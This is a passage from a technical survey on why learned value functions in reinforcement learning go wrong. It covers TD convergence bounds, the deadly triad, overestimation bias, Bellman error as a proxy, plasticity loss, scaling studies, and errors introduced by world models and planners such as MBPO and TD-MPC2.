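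The next simplest kind of value function adds up weighted features, as in the example of the light and the sound. The features stay fixed and the agent learns only the weights. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD learning with linearly weighted features converges if the data come from one endless run of the policy that it evaluates. It usually doesn't converge to the best linear fit, but they bounded how much worse the result can be:

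$$\lVert \hat V_{\text{TD}} - V^\pi \rVert \;\le\; \frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\lVert \hat V_{\text{best}} - V^\pi \rVert$$

The double bars stand for the root-mean-square value error, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 100 for one-step TD (λ = 0), 10.9 for λ = 0.9 and 1 for full returns (λ = 1). If the best linear fit has an error of 0.5, the bound allows an error of up to 50 for one-step TD.

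That figure overstates the worst case. The squared error e² of the TD solution equals the squared error b² of the best fit plus the squared distance between the two solutions, and that distance is at most γe. So e² ≤ b² + γ²e², which means e is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times b, or about 7 times b. One-step TD is then off by at most 3.5. If some choice of weights gives exactly the true values, b is 0 and TD learning finds those values.

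Large networks break most of these assumptions. They learn their own features, and programmers rarely shrink the step sizes on the required schedule. Many agents also train on a replay buffer, a store of experience from earlier versions of the policy. Even without a buffer, the policy changes whenever the agent acts on its latest estimates. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's proof doesn't cover changing policies, and they point to examples in which the policy never converges.

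Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a case in which learned features alone make the value estimates diverge. It has three states, no rewards and a single adjustable weight. As the weight grows, the three estimated values trace an outward spiral. Computing the TD targets shrinks the values slightly but also rotates them, and the point on the spiral nearest to the rotated values lies farther out than the starting point. The estimates therefore grow without bound, even though the data come from the policy being evaluated and every true value is 0. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could behave this way.

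### A weight that grows without limit

Value learning with linear features can also fail if the training data come from the wrong mix of states. In the standard example, a first state always leads to a second, which always leads back to itself. All rewards are 0. The agent estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w, so w = 0 gives the correct values.

Suppose the agent updates only the first state. Its target is γ × 2w and its current estimate is w, so each update gives

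$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(2\gamma w - w) = w\,\bigl[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\bigr]$$

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, every update multiplies w by 1.08. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting value. The target is always 1.8w, so raising w by 1 to approach it raises the target by 1.8. Murphy attributes this kind of failure to the lack of a fixed objective, since a bootstrapping learner computes its targets from its own estimates.

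Three ingredients have to come together here, and removing any of them stops the growth:

- Approximation. If each state has its own entry in a table, V(first) moves to 0.9 × V(second) and stays there. It may be wrong, but it doesn't grow.
- Bootstrapping. If the agent learns from full returns, the target is 0, and each update multiplies w by 0.9.
- Data from another policy. An agent that learns while moving through these states would spend nearly all its time in the second one, where each update multiplies w by 0.96.

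Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination the deadly triad. The weight w can grow even when the data include the second state. At γ = 0.9, with small step sizes, it grows whenever more than a third of the updates are to the first state. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 4%. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through the example with 99% of the data on the first state and notes that the updates push w away from 0. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that for any fixed sampling frequencies there is some environment and some linear feature for which this happens.

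According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, any two of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data are safe together. That would explain why TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, learned without diverging. It combined a neural network with bootstrapping, but its data came from the self-play policy it was evaluating. The claim holds for linear features but is too strong for networks in general, because the spiral example diverges with only function approximation and bootstrapping.

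A common safeguard is a target network, a copy of the value network that supplies the training targets and is updated only occasionally. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt et al., 2018), the target network slows the growth of w in this example but does not stop it. If the copy's weight is w and the agent trains fully against it, the new weight is 1.8w, which becomes the next copy's weight. Adding a second adjustable weight works better. When van Hasselt and colleagues had the agent estimate each state's value as w(x + u), where x is the original feature and u is also learned, the values rose sharply at first and then returned to 0.

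### The maximum of noisy estimates

Q-learning can also produce errors even when the mix of data is good, because its targets use the highest action value, which tends to be an overestimate.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the estimate of each action's value is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But the larger estimate is −1 only when both are −1, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. With ten such actions, the largest estimate averages 0.998.

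Bootstrapping can multiply this bias. If the bias recurs at every step of an endless task, the overestimate e satisfies e = γ(e + 0.5). At γ = 0.99, e settles at 49.5, even though the task never gives any reward. A planner that picks the plan with the highest score can have the same bias.

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to estimate its value. In the example, the second set's estimate for the chosen action is as likely to be too high as too low, so the average target is 0, the correct value.

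Double Q-learning can underestimate values instead. Suppose the actions are really worth 1 and 0, with the same noise in the estimates. The first set of estimates ranks the worse action higher a quarter of the time, so double Q-learning's average target is 0.75. The correct target is 1, and ordinary Q-learning's average is 1.25. In deep Q-learning, the second set of estimates usually comes from the target network, which is an older copy of the network being trained, so the two sets share some errors and double Q-learning only partly corrects the overestimation.

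### Why a small training error proves little

Programmers can rarely measure value error while an agent trains, because they don't know the true values. They can measure the TD error, which is the difference between an estimate and its one-step target. Its average over chance is the Bellman error, the amount by which the two sides of the Bellman equation disagree. If Δ is the value error, the Bellman error is

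$$\varepsilon(s) = \Delta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\Delta(s')\bigr]$$

Value errors in neighbouring states therefore partly cancel in the Bellman error if they have the same sign. If the agent overestimates every state by 100 and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1. Value errors that are randomly 1 or −1 also give an average absolute Bellman error of about 1. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that at this γ, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100, even when the Bellman error is averaged over every state the policy visits.

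Overestimating the value of one region can lead an agent there while barely affecting the average Bellman error. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent overestimates every state in some region by 100 but values all other states correctly. The Bellman error then has magnitude 1 on steps within the region and 99 on steps that enter it. If one step in 10,000 enters the region, those steps add about 0.01 to the average.

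If the data lack some relevant transitions, the learned values can be wrong even when the Bellman error on the data is 0, as in the earlier example of an untried action with an estimated value of 50.

To see how much this matters in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues used two methods to evaluate expert policies for five simulated robots. One minimized the Bellman error directly, adjusting both the estimate and its target. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, adjusted only the estimate and took the target from a frozen copy of the value function. The table gives their results for HalfCheetah, a running robot. Value error is shown as a fraction of the average true value, and Bellman error as a mean square.

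| Training data | Direct: Bellman error | Direct: value error | Fitted: Bellman error | Fitted: value error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The expert's own actions | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| Slightly noisy actions | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| Very noisy actions | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

With very noisy data, the direct method had by far its lowest Bellman error and its highest value error. Fitted Q-evaluation was more accurate on every noisy dataset for all five robots, despite much larger Bellman errors. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute this to the direct method's freedom to adjust the target, which lets it make both sides of the Bellman equation match at a wrong value. The loss that fitted Q-evaluation minimizes is no better a measure of accuracy than the Bellman error. The Bellman error still has some use, since it correlated strongly with value error among value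 functions trained with the same method on the expert's own data.

These results also count against an old fix for the deadly triad, which is to minimize the Bellman error directly. Leemon Baird proposed this in 1995 because it gives training a fixed objective and guarantees convergence. It works in the example with w and 2w, where the squared Bellman error, 0.64w², is smallest at w = 0. But with missing data, it may converge to badly wrong values.

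Some current systems avoid bootstrapped targets. *T1* (2026) describes a language-model agent for long tasks in a computer terminal. Its critic has 122 billion parameters, as many as the agent, and learns from full returns (γ = λ = 1). Its developers check the critic by explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for. Unlike a Bellman error, this measure compares predictions with the rewards the agent received. However, the critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested scored well on it despite being poor at picking the best next step.

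### How often deep networks diverge

In the late 2010s, researchers were puzzled that deep Q-networks, which DeepMind had trained to play Atari games, worked at all, because these agents combine all three ingredients of the triad. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested 336 variants on 57 games, three times each, for a total of 57,456 runs. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They called any estimate beyond that limit soft divergence.

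No run diverged without bound, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning. In many runs the estimates quickly passed a million and later fell back below 100, much like the toy example with a second weight. Changing each ingredient had the following effects:

| Change | Method | Runs with soft divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-step targets → ten-step targets | Q-learning | 94% → 21% |
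| Smallest network → largest network | Q-learning | 53% → 67% |
| Uniform replay → strongest preference for surprising experience | Q-learning | 52% → 77% |
| Uniform replay → strongest preference for surprising experience | Double Q-learning with a target network | 2% → 23% |

Divergence was less common with less bootstrapping and more common with a more distorted mix of data, as the theory predicts. The result for network size surprised the researchers, who had expected a more flexible network to behave more like a lookup table. With double Q-learning, about 10% of runs showed soft divergence at every network size.

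Agents with impossible value estimates tended to play worse. A few had estimates around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, presumably because the errors didn't change the ranking of actions. The test catches only impossible estimates, so these percentages don't count smaller errors, such as an estimate of 60 for a state worth 5. The networks were also tiny by today's standards, and each run was short.

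Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019, *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*) studied when updating a neural network reduces the largest error in its value estimates, as updating a table does. They used the analysis to design an algorithm that learned stably on simulated robots without target networks or double estimators, and performed about as well as the best methods of the time. So combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning does not inevitably cause instability, even in a deep network.

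### Networks that stop learning

Bounded estimates can also be wrong because the network has become less able to update them, a problem called loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of image-recognition tasks and on reinforcement-learning problems. With standard methods, the networks gradually got worse at learning, until they did no better than a shallow network. Randomly reinitializing a small share of little-used units throughout training preserved the networks' ability to learn.

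Value learning can stall when the network uses a common type of unit that outputs 0 whenever its weighted input is negative. If an update makes the input negative for all the training data, small changes to the unit's weights no longer affect its output, so the training algorithm stops adjusting them. The unit then stays dead unless later data or changes elsewhere in the network make its input positive again.

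Value networks are particularly prone to losing their ability to learn because their targets keep changing as the policy and the estimates change. Many updates toward early, mostly wrong targets can leave a network less able to fit the better targets that come later. The agent might then collect the experience needed to correct a value estimate and still fail to learn from it.

The causes of plasticity loss remain in dispute. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a unified theory with two causal mechanisms, one of which is a decline in the range of functions the network can readily learn to fit. It also proposes a remedy, sample weight decay, which improved stability and performance in its experiments. Six months later, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that many measurements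 correlate with plasticity loss but nobody has clearly identified its causes. In their experiments with PPO, the randomness of the agent's actions significantly affected how much plasticity it lost.

### Whether more data and compute help

Designers of language models can predict from small training runs how well a larger one will do. Value learning had a reputation for being less orderly. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, challenged this with three algorithms on 12 simulated control tasks. They varied σ, the number of training updates per new piece of experience, and measured how much data the agent needed to reach a given score. The results fitted the formula

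$$D(\sigma) \approx D_{\min} + \left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)^{c}$$

where D_min is the least data that the task requires, and b and c are constants fitted to the results. For example, suppose D_min is 100,000 steps, c is 0.5 and the second term is 400,000 steps at σ = 1. Raising σ to 16 cuts the second term to 100,000. The agent then needs 200,000 steps of experience instead of 500,000, but it makes 3.2 million updates instead of 500,000.

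Raising σ without adjusting other settings can make an agent worse. More updates on the same data lead to overfitting, where the TD error is low on stored experience but high on new experience. They also reduce plasticity, the network's ability to keep learning. Rybkin and colleagues reduced both problems by using smaller batches and step sizes as σ rose. They could then use runs with smaller budgets to predict the best settings for the largest budgets, which they had excluded from the fit. However, they tested only small models and agents that gathered their own data.

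Larger networks can also help or hurt value learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that simply widening or deepening value networks often makes them perform worse, but *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) found that larger models suffer less from poor TD targets and can use larger batches. The form of the training loss also matters. The critics of MuZero, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 assign probabilities to a range of possible values instead of predicting one number. In *Stop Regressing* (2024), networks trained to predict such distributions improved more reliably with size than those trained on squared error.

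*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the evidence for predictability to an actor-critic agent in two games with randomly generated levels. Its formulas held for up to 100 times more training compute than the runs used to fit them, and following them produced a record score in Craftax, a difficult survival game. However, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute.

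The strongest opposing evidence comes from *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave offline agents up to a billion recorded steps, 1,000 times the usual amount, on four long simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm has to rearrange eight cubes, and in another a humanoid has to walk through a giant maze. The researchers removed other difficulties as far as they could, replacing camera images with exact states and checking that the recordings covered what the agents needed.

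None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the eight-cube task. Success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, improved results on some tasks but didn't master any. Changes to the architecture, step size, batch size and length of training didn't fix the problem either.

Park and colleagues blame the number of steps over which errors accumulate, and they tested this explanation on a simpler task, a combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row. Each state has two actions. The right one moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step before the goal gives a reward of −1. If each one-step backup adds an error of 0.01, an estimate 4,000 steps from the goal may be off by 40. With 64-step targets, there are only about 63 backups, so the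 error is about 0.6. At the start of the lock, a wrong action adds only one step, so an error of 40 could easily hide the difference between the two actions.

In the experiment, one-step learning had much larger value errors than 64-step learning, although their TD errors were similar. The errors also grew with distance from the goal. A larger network or a smaller step size made little difference. Because the researchers knew the true values, the experiment provides direct evidence of value error, unlike the success rates on the robot tasks.

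Errors in the learned values explain only part of the failure on the robot tasks. With the eight cubes, agents had trouble succeeding at all unless their policy first chose an intermediate goal and then the actions to reach it. Even a perfect value function might not have been enough for a policy that chose every action directly. Longer targets improved results on many of the tasks, but only a method that combined them with intermediate goals made real progress on all four. That method still didn't reach 100% on every task, and more data sometimes made it worse.

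The two studies are compatible. Rybkin and colleagues predict the resources needed to reach a score that is within the algorithm's reach, so their results don't rule out a limit on scores. Their agents could also try out mistaken plans and learn from the results, while Park and colleagues' agents could not. Neither study supports a general claim that value error shrinks as training is scaled up, since Rybkin and colleagues measured scores rather than value error, and Park and colleagues found large errors that extra capacity did not remove.

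Longer targets introduce their own bias when the recorded behaviour was poor. Suppose each recorded action lowers the return by 0.1 compared with the best action. Ignoring discounting, a 64-step target includes 63 such actions after the one being evaluated, so it is 6.3 too low. A one-step target avoids this by assuming the best action from the next step onward. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) proves that this bias grows with the length of the target, up to a limit, and proposes a method that shortens the chain of backups without introducing the bias.

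Other recent methods aim for a similar compromise. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps one-step targets but adds a check between the values of distant states. If a recorded path leads in ten steps to a state worth 10, with no negative rewards on the way and a discount factor of 0.99, the best value at its start must be at least 0.99¹⁰ × 10, or about 9. Training penalizes estimates that violate this rule. When outcomes are random, the rule holds only on average, so the penalty introduces some bias. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) lets the agent choose the length of each backup, which outperformed fixed lengths across 50 tasks.

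All three methods did better than ordinary one-step learning on OGBench, the collection from which Park and colleagues took their tasks. These gains suggest that the ceiling depends on the algorithm rather than on value learning in general. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) reports improvements on 100 OGBench tasks using a learned model that predicts what would happen under the current policy. Targets that span many steps therefore need not include the recorded agent's mistakes, but they do include the model's prediction errors.

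## Errors added by the learned world model and the planner

Dreamer trains its critic mainly on sequences that its own world model generates. Even if value learning works perfectly, the critic learns the correct values for the model's version of the environment, which are wrong for the real environment wherever the model differs from it in a way that affects future reward. Planners add another kind of error because they search for plans with high scores, and a plan can score highly either because it is good or because the model or the value function overestimates its return.

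### Values for an imagined world

If an agent knows the reward function but has to learn the dynamics, an exact formula connects the model's mistakes to the value error. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, uses it to compare model-based and model-free learning. Let V_M be a policy's value function inside the model and V its value function in the real environment. For a starting state s₀,

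$$V_M(s_0) - V(s_0) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\bigl[V_M(s')\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\bigl[V_M(s')\bigr]\Bigr]$$

The outer average covers the situations the policy meets in the real environment, with earlier ones given more weight. Suppose that on one step in 100 the model predicts a next state whose value is 10 higher than the real next state's. The average in the formula is then 0.1, and at γ = 0.99 the value at the start is too high by 99 × 0.1 = 9.9.

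The error in this formula grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which Jiang describes as the best one can hope for in general, so the formula does not support model-based learning's reputation for letting small errors compound. When popular model-free methods use their estimates to choose actions, their worst-case loss often grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ).

Jiang suspects that the one-step predictions cause the problem. Many models learn by minimizing the distance between the predicted next state and the real one. A one-centimetre error in a robot's predicted position does no harm on open ground, where value barely changes over that distance, but at the edge of a cliff it can be the difference between a safe robot and a wrecked one. The usual training loss therefore limits value errors only if value changes smoothly with distance.

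A prediction can also be close to the real next state and still be impossible. When a ball in a video game may bounce left or right, a model trained on squared error predicts the average of the two frames, with a faint ball on each side. The game never produces such a frame. Taher Jafferjee and colleagues called such predictions hallucinated states in *Hallucinating Value* (2020). They studied Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton introduced in 1991, in which the agent trains its value function on steps simulated by its model as well as real ones.

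In the earlier chain, A leads to B and has a correct target of 9. Suppose the model predicts that A leads to a state that resembles B but never occurs, and the value network assigns that state a value of 50. Each imagined step then gives A a target of 0.9 × 50 = 45. If 95% of the training steps are imagined, A's learned value settles near 0.95 × 45 + 0.05 × 9 = 43.2.

An agent can correct the value of an overrated action by trying it. It can't visit a state that the learned model predicts but that doesn't exist in the real environment, so real experience corrects that state's value only indirectly, by improving the model or by changing the value network's estimates for similar states.

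Jafferjee and colleagues compared four versions of Dyna. Three update the values of real states toward the values of imagined states. The fourth runs the model backwards, imagining states that might have come before a real one and updating their values toward the real state's value. A hallucinated state then receives a meaningless value, but no real state's value is updated toward it. The results supported the hypothesis that learning from the values of hallucinated states misleads the agent.

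### Models that only have to predict reward and value

MuZero avoids some of these problems because its model predicts rewards, values and the results of the search instead of observations. Jiang examines a simplified version of this training, in which the model starts from a recorded state, simulates what follows from the recorded actions, and learns only from its errors in predicting reward.

This can favour a false model over the true one. In Jiang's example, whatever the agent does first, it lands in state A or C with equal probability. In A, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. The best policy goes left in A and right in C, so it always earns 1. The training data come from an agent that acts at random.

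- The true model picks A or C by chance. Half the time it picks the wrong one and its predicted reward is off by 1, so its average squared error is 0.5.
- A false model always predicts a state B in which both actions earn 0.5. It is always off by 0.5, so its average squared error is only 0.25.

Training therefore prefers the false model, however much data there is. Inside that model, the best policy is worth 0.5, half its true value.

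Another of Jiang's examples has no randomness in the environment. The agent chooses left or right 20 times, and only the last choice is rewarded, with 1 for left and 0 for right. A false model predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 for going right all 20 times. If the data come from random choices, they include both actions about equally often at every step, so the coverage ratio C from the earlier bound is at most 2, which is excellent. But the data contradict the false model only if the agent goes right all 20 times in some recorded episode, which happens about once in a million episodes.

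A planner that compares all the sequences immediately finds this plan, predicts 100 and gets 0. An agent that gathers its own experience could then use this result to correct its model, but an agent restricted to recorded data could not. Jiang notes that a standard model, trained to assign high probability to the recorded next states, needs far less data here, because every episode shows that the earlier choices don't affect where the agent ends up.

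MuZero shows a milder form of this weakness. In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023), Jinke He and colleagues found that trained MuZero models were inaccurate when used to evaluate policies unlike those they had learned from, which limited how much further planning could improve the agent. MuZero's policy prior reduces the effect of these errors by steering the search toward familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. However, it also makes the search less likely to find a good plan that differs greatly from what the agent already does.

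In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Claas Voelcker and colleagues (2025) proved that this family of training losses, as normally used, does not always lead to the correct model and value function, and they proposed a correction. A deterministic model can be enough to predict values accurately, though they found that a properly trained stochastic model still has advantages.

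### When one reward changes

An agent with a good world model should be able to revise its values without revisiting every state. For example, people who hear that a restaurant has closed stop setting out for it, wherever in town they are. Neuroscientists use local changes like this to test whether an animal plans with a model or relies on stored values. Harm van Seijen and colleagues adapted the idea to test artificial agents in *The LoCA Regret* (2020), where LoCA stands for local change adaptation.

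Suppose an agent learns to head for a goal that gives a reward of 4 rather than one that gives 2. The reward at the first goal then drops to 1, but the agent experiences the change only from starting points close to that goal, in an area it can't leave. When it later starts far away, it should head for the other goal at once. Van Seijen and colleagues found that MuZero fell far short of this on a variant of a simple driving task. Yi Wan and colleagues (2022) reported similar failures for DreamerV2 and an earlier agent, PlaNet.

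A short planning horizon can explain such a failure. From a distant state, the imagined plans end before they reach the changed reward, so their scores depend on values the agent learned before the change. Training on imagined sequences could update those values, but only if the model has learned the new reward. An agent's replay buffer may hold 300 records in which the goal gives a reward of 4 and 100 in which it gives 1. A model that fits them all by squared error predicts 3.25, so the goal still looks better than another goal that gives 2. Emptying the buffer would remove the outdated records, but the network would gradually forget the rest of the environment.

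Ali Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues found a simple way around this in 2023. When new experience arrives, their method deletes only the old records from nearby states. With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a deep-learning version of Dyna all adapted well to local changes in reward. The earlier failures therefore came from how these agents stored and reused experience, and did not show that learned models cannot update distant values.

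### A method that worked in one test suite and collapsed in another

Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), introduced in 2019, became one of the best-known descendants of Dyna. It adds imagined steps to the training data of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm. In its usual form, 95% of each training batch is imagined, and the agent makes 20 updates per real step, compared with one for SAC. MBPO became known for learning to control simulated robots in the OpenAI Gym test suite with much less real experience than SAC.

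Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, ran MBPO on the DeepMind Control Suite, which is similar to Gym and uses the same physics engine. With the settings that had worked in Gym, MBPO never did better than a random policy in six of 15 difficult tasks, while SAC learned in all six. Aligned Latent Models, another method in the Dyna family, also failed in these tasks but learned well once the researchers removed its imagined data.

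MBPO's critic was badly wrong in the failed tasks. Rewards in this suite lie between 0 and 1, so at γ = 0.99 their discounted sum must lie between 0 and 100. The critic's estimates were too high in the tasks with four-legged robots, and in the other failed tasks they either collapsed to about 0 or fell to around −100 million. The world model was inaccurate even on its training data. In the two tasks with a one-legged hopping robot, the model's typical error was larger than the quantities it was predicting.

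Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which has no prediction error, to see how much of the failure came from the model. The extreme underestimation largely disappeared, and MBPO began to learn in tasks where it had failed completely. It still did not consistently learn faster than SAC in four of the six tasks they tried. Loss of plasticity, which MBPO's many updates per step make worse, caused some of the remaining trouble. Periodically resetting the actor and critic helped MBPO in three tasks, but it helped SAC more.

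A follow-up paper, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2026), traced the collapse to two ordinary design choices. MBPO's model predicts the next state and the reward together, with a single training loss. When the state values are much larger than the reward, errors in the state dominate the loss and the model learns the reward poorly. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, the model's predicted rewards clustered near 0, even for steps that had earned much more.

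Imagined steps then far outnumbered the real ones in the critic's training data. For example, if every real step earns a reward of 1, the true value at γ = 0.99 is 100. If 95% of the critic's training steps are imagined with a reward of 0 and 5% are real with a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.05 and the critic learns a value of 5.

The other choice was to have the model predict the change from one state to the next. This is common and works well when states change slowly, but in the humanoid task it made the model's predictions much less certain. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled the rewards and states to comparable sizes and had the model predict the next state directly. With both changes, MBPO kept its good results in Gym and beat SAC in five of the seven tasks where it had failed completely by their new count. Either change alone left it far behind. The two hopping tasks remained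 unsolved, but removing a contact sensor, whose readings jump abruptly, let MBPO match SAC in one of them.

The diagnosis of the humanoid task is convincing because correcting the predicted rewards also corrected the critic. It is less clear why agents with a repaired model beat SAC so often when agents with a perfect model did not, although the two experiments used different sets of tasks. The collapse does not show that imagined experience fails in general, since DreamerV3 trains on imagined sequences and learns efficiently in the same suite. Small amounts of imagined data can also prevent value errors, because a model can predict the outcomes of actions that the current policy would take but that are missing from the stored data. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) uses such data to stabilize value learning.

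### Choosing the plan with the highest score

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all worth 0, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will average about 2.5, or about 3.2 with 1,000 plans. Maximization bias in Q-learning arises the same way, but in planning the bias affects the choice of action directly, even if learning has stopped.

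Real plans differ in value, so the winner is usually better than average as well as overrated. If the plans' true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the results for 100 plans are:

| Standard deviation of the errors | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

As the errors grow, the chosen plans have higher predicted scores but earn less. The planner still beats a random choice, which would earn 0 on average, but a high predicted score becomes a poor guide to what the agent will earn.

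TD-MPC2 samples 512 action sequences in each of six rounds, moving its sampling toward a weighted average of the 64 best. In the example where every plan is worth 0, the 64 best of 512 score about 1.6 on average, compared with about 3 for the single best. Averaging therefore produces less bias within a round than picking the single best would, but later rounds concentrate on regions that scored well, including any that did so because of errors. A neural network's errors also tend to be similar for similar plans, so these figures, which assume independent errors, are only a rough guide.

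### Overestimation in TD-MPC2

The most detailed study of how a planner affects value learning concerns TD-MPC2. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared its critic's estimates at the start of an episode with the average discounted return over 100 episodes. The estimates were too high in all four tasks they examined:

| Task | Numbers needed to specify an action | Value error |
| --- | --- | --- |
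| Hopper-Stand (one-legged robot) | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

An error of 2,159% means the critic predicted more than 22 times the return. In the harder tasks, the estimates did not tend to approach the true values as training continued.

These percentages compare the critic's predictions with the return TD-MPC2's policy network earns without the planner. This is the right comparison because the critic learns the policy network's values, but it makes the percentages large when the policy network earns very little. The agent usually earns more with the planner, so its actual return may be much closer to the critic's prediction.

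Lin and colleagues blame a mismatch between the actions the planner chooses and those the policy network would choose. The planner acts in the environment, so its choices fill the replay buffer, but the critic's training targets use the value of the action the policy network would take in the next state. If the planner rarely takes such actions, the buffer contains little evidence about them, and the critic has to extrapolate. Offline agents have the same problem. TD-MPC2 does gather new data, but mostly about the planner's actions.

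The paper illustrates the effect with a six-state graph with two terminal states. The agent looks one step ahead and knows all the rewards, but it overvalues one of the terminal states. Suppose the good terminal state is worth 10 and the bad one 0, but the agent values the bad one at 12. From a starting state on the left, the step toward the bad terminal state has a reward of −5. Ignoring discounting, the agent scores that route at 12 − 5 = 7 and correctly goes to the good terminal state.

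The agent can repeat this success indefinitely without finding out that the bad ending is worth 0. From a starting state on the right, neither route carries a penalty, so the agent compares 12 with 10 and goes to the bad ending. An agent that followed the learned values alone, without planning around the step penalty, would have gone there from the left as well. It would have done worse from the left but corrected its estimate sooner.

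In this small example, a single visit ends the delay. But Lin and colleagues argue that errors build up in TD-MPC2, because a worse critic produces a worse policy network, which moves further from the planner and leaves the critic with even less relevant data. They support this with an upper bound on the gap between the planner and the policy network. Under this bound, with γ = 0.99 and a horizon of three steps, the gap could grow up to about 66-fold each round of learning. They acknowledge that the bound is quite loose, and an upper bound can't show that the gap actually grows.

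A comparison of planning horizons only partly supports the argument. In the humanoid running task, the value error grew almost steadily over two million training steps with a one-step planning horizon. With a three-step horizon, it grew faster at first and then more slowly. Both versions ended with large overestimates.

The proposed remedy changes fewer than ten lines of code. The policy network still learns to choose actions with high critic values, but an extra term also rewards it for choosing actions that the planner would be likely to take. The critic's targets then involve actions for which the buffer contains evidence, and the planner can still explore freely.

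This greatly reduced the overestimation in all four tasks and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on a set of humanoid locomotion tasks. The average gain on seven DeepMind Control Suite tasks was slight, with clear improvements for the dog and little change for a simpler humanoid. In two tasks that Lin and colleagues tested further, a policy network that only imitated the planner, and was not trained to maximize the critic's estimates, did nearly as well as the full method. This supports their view that keeping the policy network close to the data is what matters.

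### Too high for the policy network, too low for the planner

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found the same mismatch but described its effect on values differently. In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, they compared TD-MPC2's planner with its policy network during training. The two performed about equally well at making a simple two-legged robot run, but the policy network struggled to make a humanoid or a dog run, while the planner did well. The value used at the end of each plan therefore describes a weaker policy than the one the agent will follow.

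A critic that perfectly predicts the policy network's return can still be wrong about the agent's return, because the agent acts using the planner. Suppose that from some state the policy network would earn 20, the planner would earn 60, and the critic predicts 45. The critic overestimates the policy network's return by 25 and underestimates the agent's by 15. Reports of overestimation and underestimation can therefore both be correct if they refer to different policies.

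Wang, Guo and colleagues propose BMPC, which trains the policy network to imitate the planner and trains a value function for the improved policy network. As the policy network imitates the planner more closely, the value at the end of a plan becomes a better estimate of the reward the agent will receive from then on.

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) repeated Lin and colleagues' measurement on another high-dimensional task, dog running. TD-MPC2's critic again overestimated values early in training, but the errors were smaller than Lin and colleagues had found, and by the end the estimates were too low. This comparison also used the policy network's return, so the choice of policy doesn't explain the reversal. Spieler and Behnke conclude that the mechanism may be more complicated than systematic overestimation. BMPC's value errors were smaller than TD-MPC2's.

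TD-MPC2 trained without its planner had small value errors but performed worse. On episodes from BMPC's much stronger policy network, its critic predicted almost the same value for every episode and far too little for the good ones. It had learned accurate values for poor behaviour but little about better behaviour. A critic trained with the planner also underestimated these episodes, but by much less. The planner therefore creates a mismatch that hurts value learning, but it also helps by finding experience that the policy network would not have found.

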